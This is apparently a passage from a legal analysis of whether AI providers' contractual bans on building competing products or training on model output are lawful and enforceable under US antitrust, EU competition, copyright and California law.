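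A developer could make a different argument based on *Microsoft*. An application that lets its users choose among several companies' models weakens each provider, much as Netscape threatened to make Windows less important. In Cursor, for example, a programmer can switch from Claude to Grok without learning a new tool. If Anthropic had a monopoly in models and used its ban to suppress such applications, a court might see the ban as protecting that monopoly. But Anthropic has kept supplying Cursor. OpenAI's approval rule for model routers could raise the same problem if OpenAI approved only routers that left out its rivals, though there is no sign that it plans to.

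A customer that a provider cuts off after years of buying would have a stronger claim than one that merely objects to the clause. Suppose a toolmaker has paid for Claude since 2024, and Anthropic launches a competing tool and closes the toolmaker's account under the ban, while still selling Claude to everyone else. The toolmaker had earlier dealings with Anthropic, which Vine never had with Facebook. Anthropic would also lose revenue by refusing the toolmaker, as the ski company did by refusing its rival, whereas Facebook charged developers nothing.

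The toolmaker would also avoid the problems that ended the Facebook cases, in which the FTC and the states sought injunctions about seven years after most of the cut-offs. It could sue for triple damages under section 2 and would have four years to do so.

The requirement that Anthropic had no other conceivable purpose would still be a serious obstacle. Anthropic might say that it feared the toolmaker would use Claude's answers to train a model, or that it was short of computing power, as it said when it withdrew capacity from Windsurf. A shortage would also weaken the claim that Anthropic gave up profit. If the toolmaker was paying $1 million a month for capacity that another customer would have bought at the same price, Anthropic lost nothing by turning it away. The toolmaker would have a stronger case if Anthropic had computing power to spare, or if its internal messages showed that its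 other explanations were pretexts.

The toolmaker would also have to prove monopoly power. The Ninth Circuit has said that courts generally require a market share of about 65%, and Boasberg, citing an appeals court's survey of the cases, noted that the Supreme Court has never found a monopoly below 75%. Anthropic's share is at most about 55% by published estimates. A claim of attempted monopolisation requires a smaller share. The Ninth Circuit has accepted 44% where new competitors faced high barriers and existing ones could not expand, and a shortage of computing power might show that Anthropic's existing competitors cannot expand. But an attempt claim also requires unlawful conduct, so the toolmaker would still have to satisfy *Aspen Skiing*.

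A developer objecting to the clause itself is therefore better off suing under section 1, although harm to competition would be hard to prove. The Facebook rulings are less of an obstacle there because the FTC and the states challenged the rules only under section 2, so the judges were not asked to decide whether the rules were agreements that unreasonably restrained trade.

A provider that lost such a case could delete the clause, announce that it does not sell to companies with competing products, and close their accounts when it found them. If it did this without asking customers to agree to anything, *Colgate* would probably protect it from section 1. The toolmaker would then lose all access to the model, whereas the clause had only limited what it could use the model to build.

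## How does European competition law treat such bans?

European competition law would probably leave most of the bans alone while a provider's market share is modest, but it would restrain a dominant provider more than American law does. The closest case is Meta's October 2025 ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union all ordered Meta to let the chatbots back in during their investigations. None of these cases is about a contract that forbids customers to build a rival with an AI model, so they apply to Claude or GPT only by analogy.

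### The 2022 block exemption

Article 101 covers agreements, and a customer that accepts a provider's standard terms has normally made one. An agreement that breaches the article is void. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, issues block exemptions that clear whole categories of agreement in advance, so firms don't have to defend every contract separately.

The EU's 2022 regulation on vertical agreements exempts a contract if neither side has more than 30% of the relevant market and the contract contains no hardcore restriction, such as a fixed resale price. The supplier's share is measured in the market where it sells, and the buyer's in the market where it buys. The buyer's share has counted in every case since 2010, according to Clifford Chance (2023). If either share exceeds 30%, a court or regulator must examine the contract's effects without presuming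 that it is unlawful.

In Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, Google has 9% of model spending, well under the 30% ceiling, while OpenAI has 31%, just over it, and Anthropic has 55%, far over it. Those figures cover American companies' spending, and European shares may differ. Under the regulation, market shares are based on the previous calendar year's sales, and a firm that rises above 30% keeps the exemption for two more calendar years after the year in which it first did so. If Anthropic first passed 30% in Europe in 2025, its ban could stay exempt until the end of 2027.

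The regulation has a special rule for "non-compete obligations," which directly or indirectly cause the buyer not to make, buy, sell or resell goods or services that compete with those it buys under the contract. A promise to buy more than 80% of one's needs from the supplier also counts. The exemption covers such obligations for up to five years. An obligation that lasts longer or has no end date loses the exemption, though the rest of the contract keeps it.

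The AI providers' bans fit this definition poorly, because a customer of OpenAI or Google may still make a competing model without their help. Anthropic's ban has another problem, because the definition covers only products that compete with what the customer is buying. An API customer buys access to Claude, but a coding tool competes with Claude Code, a different product. The definition fits better if the customer's plan includes Claude Code, and best with Anthropic's rule against duplicating its services, which may apply even to work the customer does by hand. A developer could also argue that the bans indirectly restrict it from making competing products, because a company whose programmers all use Claude can't easily keep it out of one project.

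For now, it makes little difference whether a ban counts as a non-compete obligation. If it does not, the general exemption covers it below a 30% market share. If it does, the five-year limit on such obligations matters only to a customer that cannot leave. As Van Bael & Bellis explained in *EC adopts new VBER alongside new VGL* (2022), the exemption now covers contracts that renew automatically past five years, provided the buyer can realistically terminate them from then on. A developer that pays by the token can stop at any time, and the bans seem to end with the contract.

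The Commission worries about ordinary non-compete obligations mainly because they keep other suppliers out of the market. If most shops may stock only one maker's goods, a new maker has few places to sell. An AI provider's ban instead stops the customer itself from competing with the provider. The regulation allows at least one similar restriction, under which a supplier of components may forbid its buyers to resell them to firms that would use them to make the same type of goods as the supplier makes.

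The Commission can still remove the exemption by declaring that the regulation no longer applies to similar restraints by several suppliers when those restraints cover more than 50% of a market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ban competing models, and Menlo attributes 95% of American spending to them. European regulators can therefore directly address the problem of parallel contracts in *Standard Stations*.

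### When the customer is a competitor

The block exemption generally does not cover agreements between competitors, including firms that could realistically become competitors soon. This is a serious problem for Anthropic, because a ban on competing products only matters when a customer competes or wants to.

The regulation makes an exception for a supplier that sells services at several levels of the market to a buyer that sells only at the retail level. It would cover a telephone company that supplies independent phone shops and also runs its own. It is less clear whether the exception covers an application developer such as Cursor, which sells to the final user but turns the model into a different product instead of passing it on, and has also developed its own model. If a court decided that Cursor was not a retailer, Anthropic's ban would lose the exemption at any market share.

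Losing the exemption would not make the ban unlawful. The developer would still have to show that the ban restricts competition, and would face the same unfavorable facts as in an American court, mainly that OpenAI and Google sell models without such a ban on applications.

Anthropic's defences would be weaker than in the United States, however. European law also accepts restraints that are ancillary to a lawful deal, but in its 2014 *MasterCard* ruling the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a restraint is not objectively necessary merely because the deal would be harder or less profitable without it. Anthropic could hardly argue that selling Claude would be impossible without a ban on competing applications, because its main competitors sell models without one. It could instead seek an individual exemption, but it would have to prove that the ban brings benefits, that customers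 receive a fair share of them, that nothing milder would achieve them, and that the ban does not eliminate competition. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that a milder alternative would work nearly as well.

### Technology licences

A separate block exemption covers technology licences, in which one company authorises another to use technology rights, such as patents or software copyright, to produce goods or services. The Commission adopted the current version, Regulation 2026/877, on April 16, 2026, and it replaced the 2014 regulation on May 1 (Cuatrecasas, *European Commission revises rules on technology transfer agreements*, 2026). Contracts that met the old rules have until April 30, 2027 to comply with the new ones, according to Osborne Clarke.

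Access to a model through an API probably falls outside the technology rules. The developer is buying a service, since it receives answers while the software and weights stay on the provider's machines. A licence to download a model and build a product on it comes much closer to being covered. A ban on competing models would therefore probably fall under the technology rules if it appeared in such a licence, and under the vertical rules if it appeared in OpenAI's or Google's API terms.

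The technology licensing rules have been stricter about limits on what the licensee develops for itself. The 2014 regulation did not exempt a clause that stopped a licensee from exploiting its own technology or doing its own research, unless the clause was indispensable to keep the licensor's know-how from reaching others. *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (Cooley, 2026) describes the reform as an update that leaves the underlying logic unchanged.

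The new guidelines also discuss data licensing, but that discussion seems a poor fit for a ban on training with a model's output. A data licence normally lets a company use someone else's data, whereas Anthropic passes any rights it has in Claude's output to the customer.

### Google's contracts with phone makers

A claim under Article 102 requires dominance, which is easier to prove than monopoly power under American law. The Court of Justice has long treated a lasting market share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional, while American courts usually require about 65% or more. Anthropic's 55% might therefore be enough in Europe if its share there is similar and lasts.

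The leading recent case concerns Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Android is open source, so anyone may modify it and use the result in a phone. But phone makers also wanted Google Search and Google's app store, the Play Store, which are not open source. Google licensed these only to companies that promised not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission found that these "anti-fragmentation agreements" had stopped large manufacturers from selling phones running Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android.

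In 2018 the Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion for these agreements and two other kinds of contract. One required phone makers to pre-install Google's search app and its Chrome browser. Under the other, Google paid them a share of advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a competing search service on a set range of devices. In 2022 the General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, rejected the finding about these payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026, making the fine final.

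Two points in the court's summary of the ruling, *Google Android* (2026), would help developers elsewhere. The Commission did not have to reconstruct how the market would have developed without the agreements, because it had presented enough evidence of their harmful effects. It also did not have to show that Google could shut out equally efficient rivals. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, a note for the law firm Skadden, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make abuse easier to prove. A European regulator could therefore need less evidence than an American plaintiff of what developers would have built without a ban.

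Google argued that incompatible versions of Android would cause problems for users and developers, but the courts did not accept this as a justification for the agreements.

The promise Google required of phone makers was much more restrictive than the AI providers' bans. A phone maker that sold 20 models and wanted to use Amazon's version of Android on one of them would have risked losing the Play Store on the other 19, even though the new phone used nothing from Google except what was free to everyone. Under Anthropic's ban, a customer may build a coding tool with Gemini and keep using Claude for everything else. The ban would be comparable to Google's restriction if Anthropic sold Claude only to companies that made no competing tools at all.

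### Android Auto

Before 2025, a dominant firm in Europe could usually refuse to share its facilities with a rival. In the *Bronner* case (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable to the rival, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner has no objective justification. The newspaper could reach readers through shops and the post, so it was unlikely to meet that test.

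The court limited *Bronner* in a case about Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 Enel X Italia launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving electric-car charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million (SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025)). Google had a strong argument under *Bronner* because JuicePass had continued to succeed without Android Auto.

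On February 25, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Google's refusal to let a rival's app use Android Auto could be an abuse even if access was not indispensable. The indispensability requirement from *Bronner* protects a firm that builds something for its own use, because the firm might not build it if it had to share it. Google, however, had developed Android Auto partly so that other companies' apps could use it. In that situation, a refusal can be an abuse if access would make the rival's app more attractive to consumers. Harm to competition still matters, but Van Bael & Bellis (2025) call the required analysis cursory, because the refusal only has to be capable of causing harm.

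A platform owner can still refuse access if granting it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. If the only obstacle is that the owner has not yet built the template that kind of app needs, it must build one within a reasonable time and may charge a suitable price for it. Italy's highest administrative court confirmed Google's infringement on October 29, 2025.

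### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

Two weeks before that confirmation, on October 15, 2025, Meta gave European regulators a chance to apply the new rule to AI. It changed the terms of the WhatsApp Business API, which businesses use to exchange messages with customers, to exclude "providers and developers of artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies." OpenAI, Perplexity and the smaller Spanish company Luzia were among the AI companies that had used the API to offer their assistants on WhatsApp. The ban applied to new services immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. It covered only companies whose main offering was the AI itself, so a travel agent could still answer customers with a chatbot. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available in WhatsApp.

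Italy acted first because its competition authority was already investigating Meta. The authority had opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it added the new terms to the case on November 25. On December 24 the Italian Competition Authority (2025), in *A576*, announced an order suspending the terms in Italy while the case continued. It considered the terms a likely abuse that could do serious and irreparable harm to competition. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* quotes, in translation, the November decision's reasons for urgency, which included the "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models at this moment and Meta's exclusive access to an "enormous" number of users.

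The Commission opened a case for the rest of the European Economic Area in December. The French startup Agentik, a Spanish rival and the developer of an assistant called Poke.com had complained, according to GDN Online. In February 2026 the Commission warned Meta that it might order the company to restore access. Meta responded in March by readmitting AI assistants for a fee, and in May it offered one free month.

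Neither offer satisfied the Commission. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that had applied before October 15, including free access for general-purpose assistants. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it does not comply. The Commission explained in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) that WhatsApp appeared to be dominant in messaging apps, and that Meta had apparently denied other companies access to something it had developed for their use and previously opened to them. The situation in the Android Auto case was almost the same.

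How the Commission treated the fee could matter even more to AI developers. It considered the fee equivalent to a ban because, as its competition chief said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors." She did not say how she had reached that conclusion. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that OpenAI and other very large companies would now use free of charge a product that many European businesses pay for. That objection is fair when applied to OpenAI, but much less so when applied to Luzia.

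Italy closed its own case on June 8 because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy. In August, Meta appealed to the General Court against the Commission's order, according to Slaughter and May, which represents the company.

A Brazilian case concerned the same terms and went further on fees. The AI assistants Luzia and Zapia complained to the competition authority CADE on November 21, 2025, and its investigators suspended the terms on January 12, 2026. A federal court lifted the suspension later that month at Meta's request, then reversed itself and found CADE's order proportionate. Meta told CADE's tribunal that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that AI companies did not need WhatsApp to compete. The tribunal unanimously rejected the appeal on March 4, finding that excluding every outside AI tool was disproportionate and that the order only preserved the earlier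 situation.

Meta then began charging for messages the chatbots sent to Brazilian users, arguing that the order did not forbid charges and that the fee was reasonable. In April the tribunal ruled that Meta had disobeyed the order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until it complied. The commissioner who wrote the opinion linked the charges to "constructive refusal to deal," in which a firm formally offers access but on terms so costly that they amount to a refusal.

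| Authority | Interim order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 24, 2025: suspend the new terms | Closed its case on June 8, 2026, after the Commission took over |
| Brazil | January 12, 2026: suspend the new terms | Tribunal upheld the order in March and a daily fine in April |
| European Commission | June 9, 2026: restore free access on the old terms | Meta appealed in August; main investigation continued |

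These were temporary orders, which need less proof than a final decision. The Commission only had to find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had used this power once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* recounts an earlier order, made in 2001 against the data company IMS Health, which a court suspended within months and the Commission later withdrew.

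Steptoe expects the final decision to turn on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive to them. This is the *Bronner* test, which the Android Auto ruling held does not apply to platforms built for outsiders. Meta could argue that the test still applies because it built the API for shops and airlines to talk to their customers, not for rival assistants. That argument is harder to make because Meta let rival assistants use the API until January.

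### Would the same reasoning reach AI models?

The Android Auto ruling fits AI providers' APIs well in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic developed their APIs for other companies to build on. If a dominant provider cut off a toolmaker that competed with it, the toolmaker would not have to prove that the model was indispensable. It also would not have to show, as it would in the Ninth Circuit, that the provider's only conceivable purpose was to exclude it.

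Dominance would be harder to establish for an AI model provider than in Meta's case. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, so an assistant that moves to another messaging app loses most of those users. A coding tool that moves from Claude to GPT loses only the users who wanted Claude in particular. The availability of other models would also make it harder to show that the refusal could damage competition.

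The AI providers also restrict less than Meta, which shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp altogether. Anthropic's ban, read narrowly, still lets a rival tool run on Claude. A court that followed the WhatsApp reasoning might therefore find it abusive to cut off a rival's access and still allow the contract ban. In American law, by contrast, the difficulty is usually finding any rule against the cut-off.

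AI providers have a defence that Meta lacked, because their computing power is limited. WhatsApp needs few resources to carry a chatbot's text message, but every answer from Claude uses scarce chips. A regulator would still want evidence of the shortage. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

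European law is also stricter about high prices. The conduct unsuccessfully challenged in *linkLine* is a recognised abuse in Europe, called a margin squeeze, and the Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that it can exist even if the input is not indispensable. The usual test is whether the dominant firm's own retail business could make a profit if it paid the price it charges rivals. Suppose a provider sells its coding tool for $20 a month and the average subscriber uses $25 worth of the model at the price developers pay. The tool would lose money if the provider paid that price, so an equally efficient toolmaker could not match it. If the model use came to $12, the tool might well pass the test, depending on its other costs. Cursor's complaint about paying retail prices for Claude would be a serious claim in Europe if Anthropic were dominant there.

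### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 also restrains the largest platforms, without requiring proof of abuse. It applies to "gatekeepers," companies that the Commission designates because they control an important gateway between businesses and consumers. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

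The largest AI providers may well be big enough to be gatekeepers under the EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act, but the Act's list of services does not include foundation models. It covers search engines, social networks, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, among others. A chatbot that books taxis or controls other apps might count as a virtual assistant, but that would not obviously cover the API through which developers buy access to the model behind it. Google's duties as a gatekeeper for search or Android do not extend automatically to the Gemini API.

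The Meta chatbot case shows how specific the Digital Markets Act's obligations are. The Commission brought the case under Article 102, even though WhatsApp was already on its list of gatekeeper services. One likely reason is that the act requires app stores, search engines and social networks to give businesses fair access, but does not require this of messaging apps. They must instead let rival messaging services connect.

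If lawmakers added foundation models to the Digital Markets Act's list of core platform services, the act's rule on data might help developers more than its rules on access. The data rule bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that its business customers generate on its service to compete with them. An AI provider bound by this rule could not study a fast-growing coding startup's token counts to decide whether to launch its own coding tool. Providers' contracts mostly leave such information unprotected.

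### The Data Act

The Data Act, by contrast, itself forbids some competing products. Since September 12, 2025, it has given users of connected products, such as cars, tractors and factory machines, a right to the data those products generate and to have the manufacturer send it to another company. But neither the user nor that company may use the data to develop a product that competes with the one it came from.

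A farmer can therefore ask for a tractor's sensor readings and pass them to an independent repair firm. The firm may use them to predict when a part will fail, even if the manufacturer sells the same forecasts, but not to design a tractor. According to the act's preamble, the ban protects the incentive to invest in such products, and extending it to related services would discourage innovation.

OpenAI's and Google's bans resemble this compromise, since they protect the model against copying but let customers sell services built on it. Anthropic's ban is more like a rule that would stop the repair firm from selling its forecasts once the manufacturer had a forecasting service. The comparison is imperfect because the act forces manufacturers to share their data and its ban compensates them for that, while AI providers choose to sell access and set their own price.

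Another part of the Data Act could work against the providers, because it makes unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another without real negotiation. The Act presumes that a term is unfair if it stops a business from making adequate use of data that the business provided or generated during the contract. A startup could argue that it generated a model's answers by writing the prompts, so a ban on training with those answers is presumed unfair. The provider would reply that its model generated the answers, and that a customer who may publish them, sell them and build products on them already has adequate use.

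## Would a court enforce the ban?

An American court would probably enforce Anthropic's ban on building competing products unless the customer showed that the ban did competition more harm than good. A court would be less likely to enforce a ban on training models with a provider's output, because copyright law may override it. Court rulings on these bans would change little for most developers, since a provider can close their accounts without going to court.

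A court could refuse to enforce the ban even if it doesn't break competition law. A developer who sues under the Sherman Act usually has to define a market and prove harm to competition in it. But if the provider sues the developer for breach of contract, the developer needs only a reason for the court not to enforce the ban. Some of those reasons don't depend on market share, so even a provider with 2% of the market could lose.

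In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in detail against enforcement. They found that providers had suspended accounts, but that none had yet sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. In the later disputes over Windsurf, OpenAI, xAI and Cursor, the providers again relied on withdrawing access. Predictions about enforcement therefore rest on cases about other subjects, such as song lyrics and social media posts.

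### What the provider owns

A software company can normally sue for copyright infringement, as well as breach of contract, when a customer copies its program in a way the licence forbids. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI providers can do this, because the providers probably own no copyright in their models' output. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that copyright requires a human author, and it compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, but the machine determines the rhymes and the words. Any claim to the text would belong to the user who shaped or edited it.

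The model's weights may not qualify for copyright either, since an automated process sets them, and an API customer never receives them. The software that runs a model is more likely to qualify, but a company can distil the model without copying that software.

Anthropic's terms pass on its rights in Claude's output only to customers who comply. If Henderson and Lemley are right, that threat is weaker because Anthropic has few rights to withhold. But competitors might then be free to copy any part of a customer's code that no human wrote.

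Without copyright, the provider has to sue for breach of contract. Business customers have to open an account and accept the terms, so the contract is easy to prove against them, but it does not bind anyone who never agreed to it. In January 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken its terms by collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages, because Bright Data could reach them without logging in.

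The ban has a similar gap for distillation. Users post chatbot answers online and researchers collect them into public datasets, so a company can train a model on GPT's answers without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI requires its business customers to hold their own users to the ban, but that requirement does not bind someone who only downloads a dataset.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

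Even a customer that agreed to the ban may have a defence. The federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The reasoning is that Congress deliberately left some material free for anyone to copy, and companies should not be able to use contracts to restrict it. Unlike a copyright, a contract binds only the people who accept it, and courts disagree about whether this difference prevents preemption.

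In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a database, although the buyer could only take or leave the terms. Many courts have followed the decision.

The appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions and showing them in search results. Google said it had paid the owners of the lyrics. Genius did not own them, so it sued over its terms of service. It lost because the court considered its claim equivalent to a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley think a provider suing over distillation would be in almost exactly the same position, since it would also be using a contract to stop people from copying text it does not own.

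William Alsup, a federal judge in northern California, reached a similar result by another route in May 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup decided that enforcing X's terms would frustrate the purposes of the Copyright Act. X had only a licence to display its users' posts, but its terms would have let it exclude others as if it owned them. The terms would also have removed the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

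Alsup contrasted X's "massive regime of adhesive terms" with a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. By that reasoning, a developer on a provider's standard terms has a better defence than a company like Cursor, which negotiated its own contract. But other judges do not have to follow him, and it is unclear which approach the Ninth Circuit would take.

Henderson and Lemley also point out that AI providers defend training their models on text from billions of web pages as fair use, yet their terms would deny the same defence to anyone who trains on their output. A judge may find this inconsistency unattractive, but consistency is not a legal requirement, and a provider could answer that its own customers agreed not to train on its output.

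These cases fit OpenAI's ban better than Anthropic's. OpenAI restricts what customers do with output, much as Genius restricted what visitors did with lyrics. Anthropic restricts what customers use its service to build. A toolmaker that has Claude write and test software for six months is using Anthropic's computing power as well as copying Claude's text, and a court could reasonably see a limit on that use as different from copyright. Anthropic's broader ban might therefore survive preemption more easily than OpenAI's narrower one. This argument would be weaker if Anthropic used its ban against distillation.

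Providers could avoid much of this risk by charging for what they now forbid. Courts usually enforce a promise to pay, even in jurisdictions where they readily find other contract terms preempted. OpenAI could, for instance, charge more for output to customers who want to train models on it, though it would then be selling to its competitors.

A provider might also bring claims other than breach of contract, but those can be preempted too. Alsup's preemption ruling covered X's claim that Bright Data had interfered with X's contracts with its users. Laws against bypassing digital locks are unlikely to help the provider either, because they protect copyrighted works and a paying customer doesn't break a lock to get an answer from the model.

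### Copyright misuse

Copyright misuse is a defence to an infringement claim. A court will not enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something the copyright does not cover. The defence comes from patent law, and the Fourth Circuit applied it to software in *Lasercomb America, Inc. v. Reynolds* (1990).

Lasercomb and Holiday Steel both made steel rule dies, which cut and score cardboard for folding into boxes. Lasercomb wrote a program called Interact for designing the dies and licensed four copies to Holiday Steel. Holiday Steel got around the copy protection, made three more copies for itself, and then sold an almost identical program as its own. The trial judge awarded Lasercomb $105,000 and banned further sales.

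Lasercomb's standard licence forbade customers to write or sell any computer-assisted die-making software for 99 years. Holiday Steel's president and its programmer admitted copying Lasercomb's software, but they won their appeal on infringement because the court found that Lasercomb had misused its copyright by imposing this ban. The copyright let Lasercomb stop people copying its code, but gave it no control over the idea of designing dies by computer. The judges added that "a misuse need not be a violation of antitrust law," so nobody had to define a market or weigh the clause's effects. Holiday Steel had never signed the standard licence, but this made no difference because at least one other customer had.

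Lasercomb kept its copyright, however, and could sue again once it had ended the misuse. The two men also remained liable for fraud because Holiday Steel had lied to Lasercomb about the copy protection, and the trial judge had to recalculate those damages.

A copyright misuse defense can succeed where an antitrust claim fails, as in the Fifth Circuit's *Alcatel USA, Inc. v. DGI Technologies, Inc.* (1999). DSC, which later became Alcatel, made telephone switches and licensed their software only for use with its own equipment. DGI sold compatible expansion cards, and to develop one of them its engineers copied DSC's software at a customer's office. A jury found that DSC had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act, but the trial judge overturned that finding, partly because DGI had not proved that expansion cards for DSC's switches were a separate market. The appeals court agreed with the judge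 but removed the parts of the injunction based on copyright, because DSC had used its copyright in the software to control the sale of cards on which it had no patent. DGI still had to pay for taking trade secrets.

In the same decision, the Fifth Circuit rejected another claim that a provider might make against a company that distils its model. A jury had agreed with DSC that DGI unfairly exploited the time, labour and money DSC had put into its products. The court held that copyright law preempted this claim, at least where the works had copyright protection.

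Anthropic's ban is much milder than Lasercomb's, which barred customers from writing die-making software at all. Anthropic's ban seems to end with the contract, and it lets customers write competing software without Claude. Anthropic's rule against duplicating its services is closer to Lasercomb's clause because it may cover work done without Claude.

A more basic problem for customers is that misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, and there is no such claim if Anthropic sues a toolmaker only for breach of contract. Without copyright in the output, the provider would have to rely on its contract, and the customer would lose this defence. *Lasercomb* did not settle whether misuse can defeat a contract claim. The trial judge had also found a breach of contract but ordered only the company to pay for it, and the company had gone bankrupt and was not part of the appeal.

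The doctrine could still make it harder for a provider to enforce a copyright it does have. Suppose a rival copied the source code of Claude Code and Anthropic sued for infringement. The rival could argue misuse because Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to build competing products, and under *Lasercomb* it could raise this defense even if it had never been a customer. Anthropic would reply that the ban comes from its control of a service, not from its copyright in a program. That reply is plausible, but terms that banned only distillation would be easier to defend.

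### California's law on restraints of trade

California, where the main providers are based, is known for its hostility to no-compete clauses. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it leaves someone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind." In 2008 the state's highest court relied on it to strike down an accounting firm's no-compete clause for employees, without asking whether the clause was reasonable. If courts treated AI contracts the same way, a developer could defeat Anthropic's ban without showing that it was unreasonable.

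They do not, because of the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020). Ixchel, a small biotechnology company, was developing a drug for a rare nerve disease with a partner, Forward. Biogen sold a multiple sclerosis drug with the same active ingredient. Biogen paid Forward $1.25 billion to settle a patent dispute, and Forward agreed to end its contract with Ixchel and stop developing drugs with that ingredient. Ixchel argued that section 16600 made this promise void.

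The court held that section 16600 covers contracts between businesses, but that judges must apply the rule of reason to them. It kept the stricter rule for no-compete clauses that apply after a job ends or a business is sold. The judges feared that extending the stricter rule to other business contracts would threaten ordinary franchises and exclusive supply contracts. They left the federal courts to decide whether Biogen's clause was reasonable.

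A developer who invokes section 16600 against an AI provider would therefore face much the same problem as under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the developer could still buy models from other companies. Providers could also quote the Supreme Court of California, which has said that restrictions between businesses can protect research from exploitation by contractual partners. Providers make a similar argument about distillation, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a customer from writing a legal research tool.

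Older California cases suggest that the provider's purpose would matter. In 1922 the court struck down a contract that required a lobster seller to supply only one buyer in a particular area, because the aim was to monopolise the lobster trade there. In 1937 it upheld a contract in which a merchant bought whiskey only from one distillery and became its sole merchant in California, because the aim was to build up sales. Internal messages showing that Anthropic wrote its ban to stop customers from copying Claude would therefore help Anthropic, while messages about keeping rival coding tools off the market would hurt it.

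A freelance programmer might argue that Anthropic's ban restrains a person's trade, so a court should apply the stricter rule. The argument would probably fail because the freelancer is a customer, not a former employee, and can still build anything without Claude.

Henderson and Lemley are more optimistic about challenges on competition grounds. They accept that companies may generally choose their customers, but think courts are more suspicious of a company that supplies only those who agree not to compete. They cite a March 2024 decision in which a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against LinkedIn, alleging that it gave better API access to companies that signed no-compete agreements. But the judge decided only that the complaint was sufficient to proceed, and a year earlier the D.C. Circuit had upheld Facebook's rule against using its tools to copy its main products.

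### What a customer would gain by winning

If a court held Anthropic's ban void, Anthropic could still end a toolmaker's standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It would lose only the right to suspend the toolmaker immediately for breaking the ban, so the toolmaker would gain about a month of access.

A ruling that the ban is void would be more useful to an OpenAI customer with a long contract, because under its May 2025 terms OpenAI can generally end a contract early only for a serious breach. If the customer had trained a competing model on GPT's answers, the ruling could require OpenAI to keep supplying the customer for the rest of the contract, which might be another eight months.

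Providers also have reasons not to sue. Website owners and authors are suing several of them for using scraped material. If a provider persuaded a judge to enforce its terms against someone who copied its output, the ruling would strengthen website terms that forbid scraping. If it lost, its competitors would learn that they could distil its models without much legal risk. A provider can avoid both risks by closing the account instead.

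Even an unenforceable clause can influence what people build. A startup's founders may drop a product because the terms seem to forbid it, or because a potential investor's lawyer objects, and no court will hear about it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites research finding that one-sided terms can keep deterring people even after the law makes them void. It recommends that lawmakers consider penalties for companies that use such terms, since a company loses little by keeping a void clause in its contract.

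### Arbitration and class actions

A customer may be unable to challenge a ban in court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose ruling is usually confidential and does not set a binding precedent. A class action waiver prevents customers from suing as a group.

Newman and Sawicki studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found arbitration clauses in 51% and class action waivers in 47%. Both were more common in an earlier study of online terms in other industries, at 66% and 65%. The sample covers widely available tools, and business contracts for API access may differ.

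Class action waivers hurt small developers most, because proving harm to competition requires expensive economic evidence. Suppose a ban costs each of 500 startups $40,000, and the evidence needed to prove that it is unlawful costs $2 million. Together the startups could win up to $60 million after a court tripled their damages, but a startup suing alone would have to spend the same $2 million to win at most $120,000.

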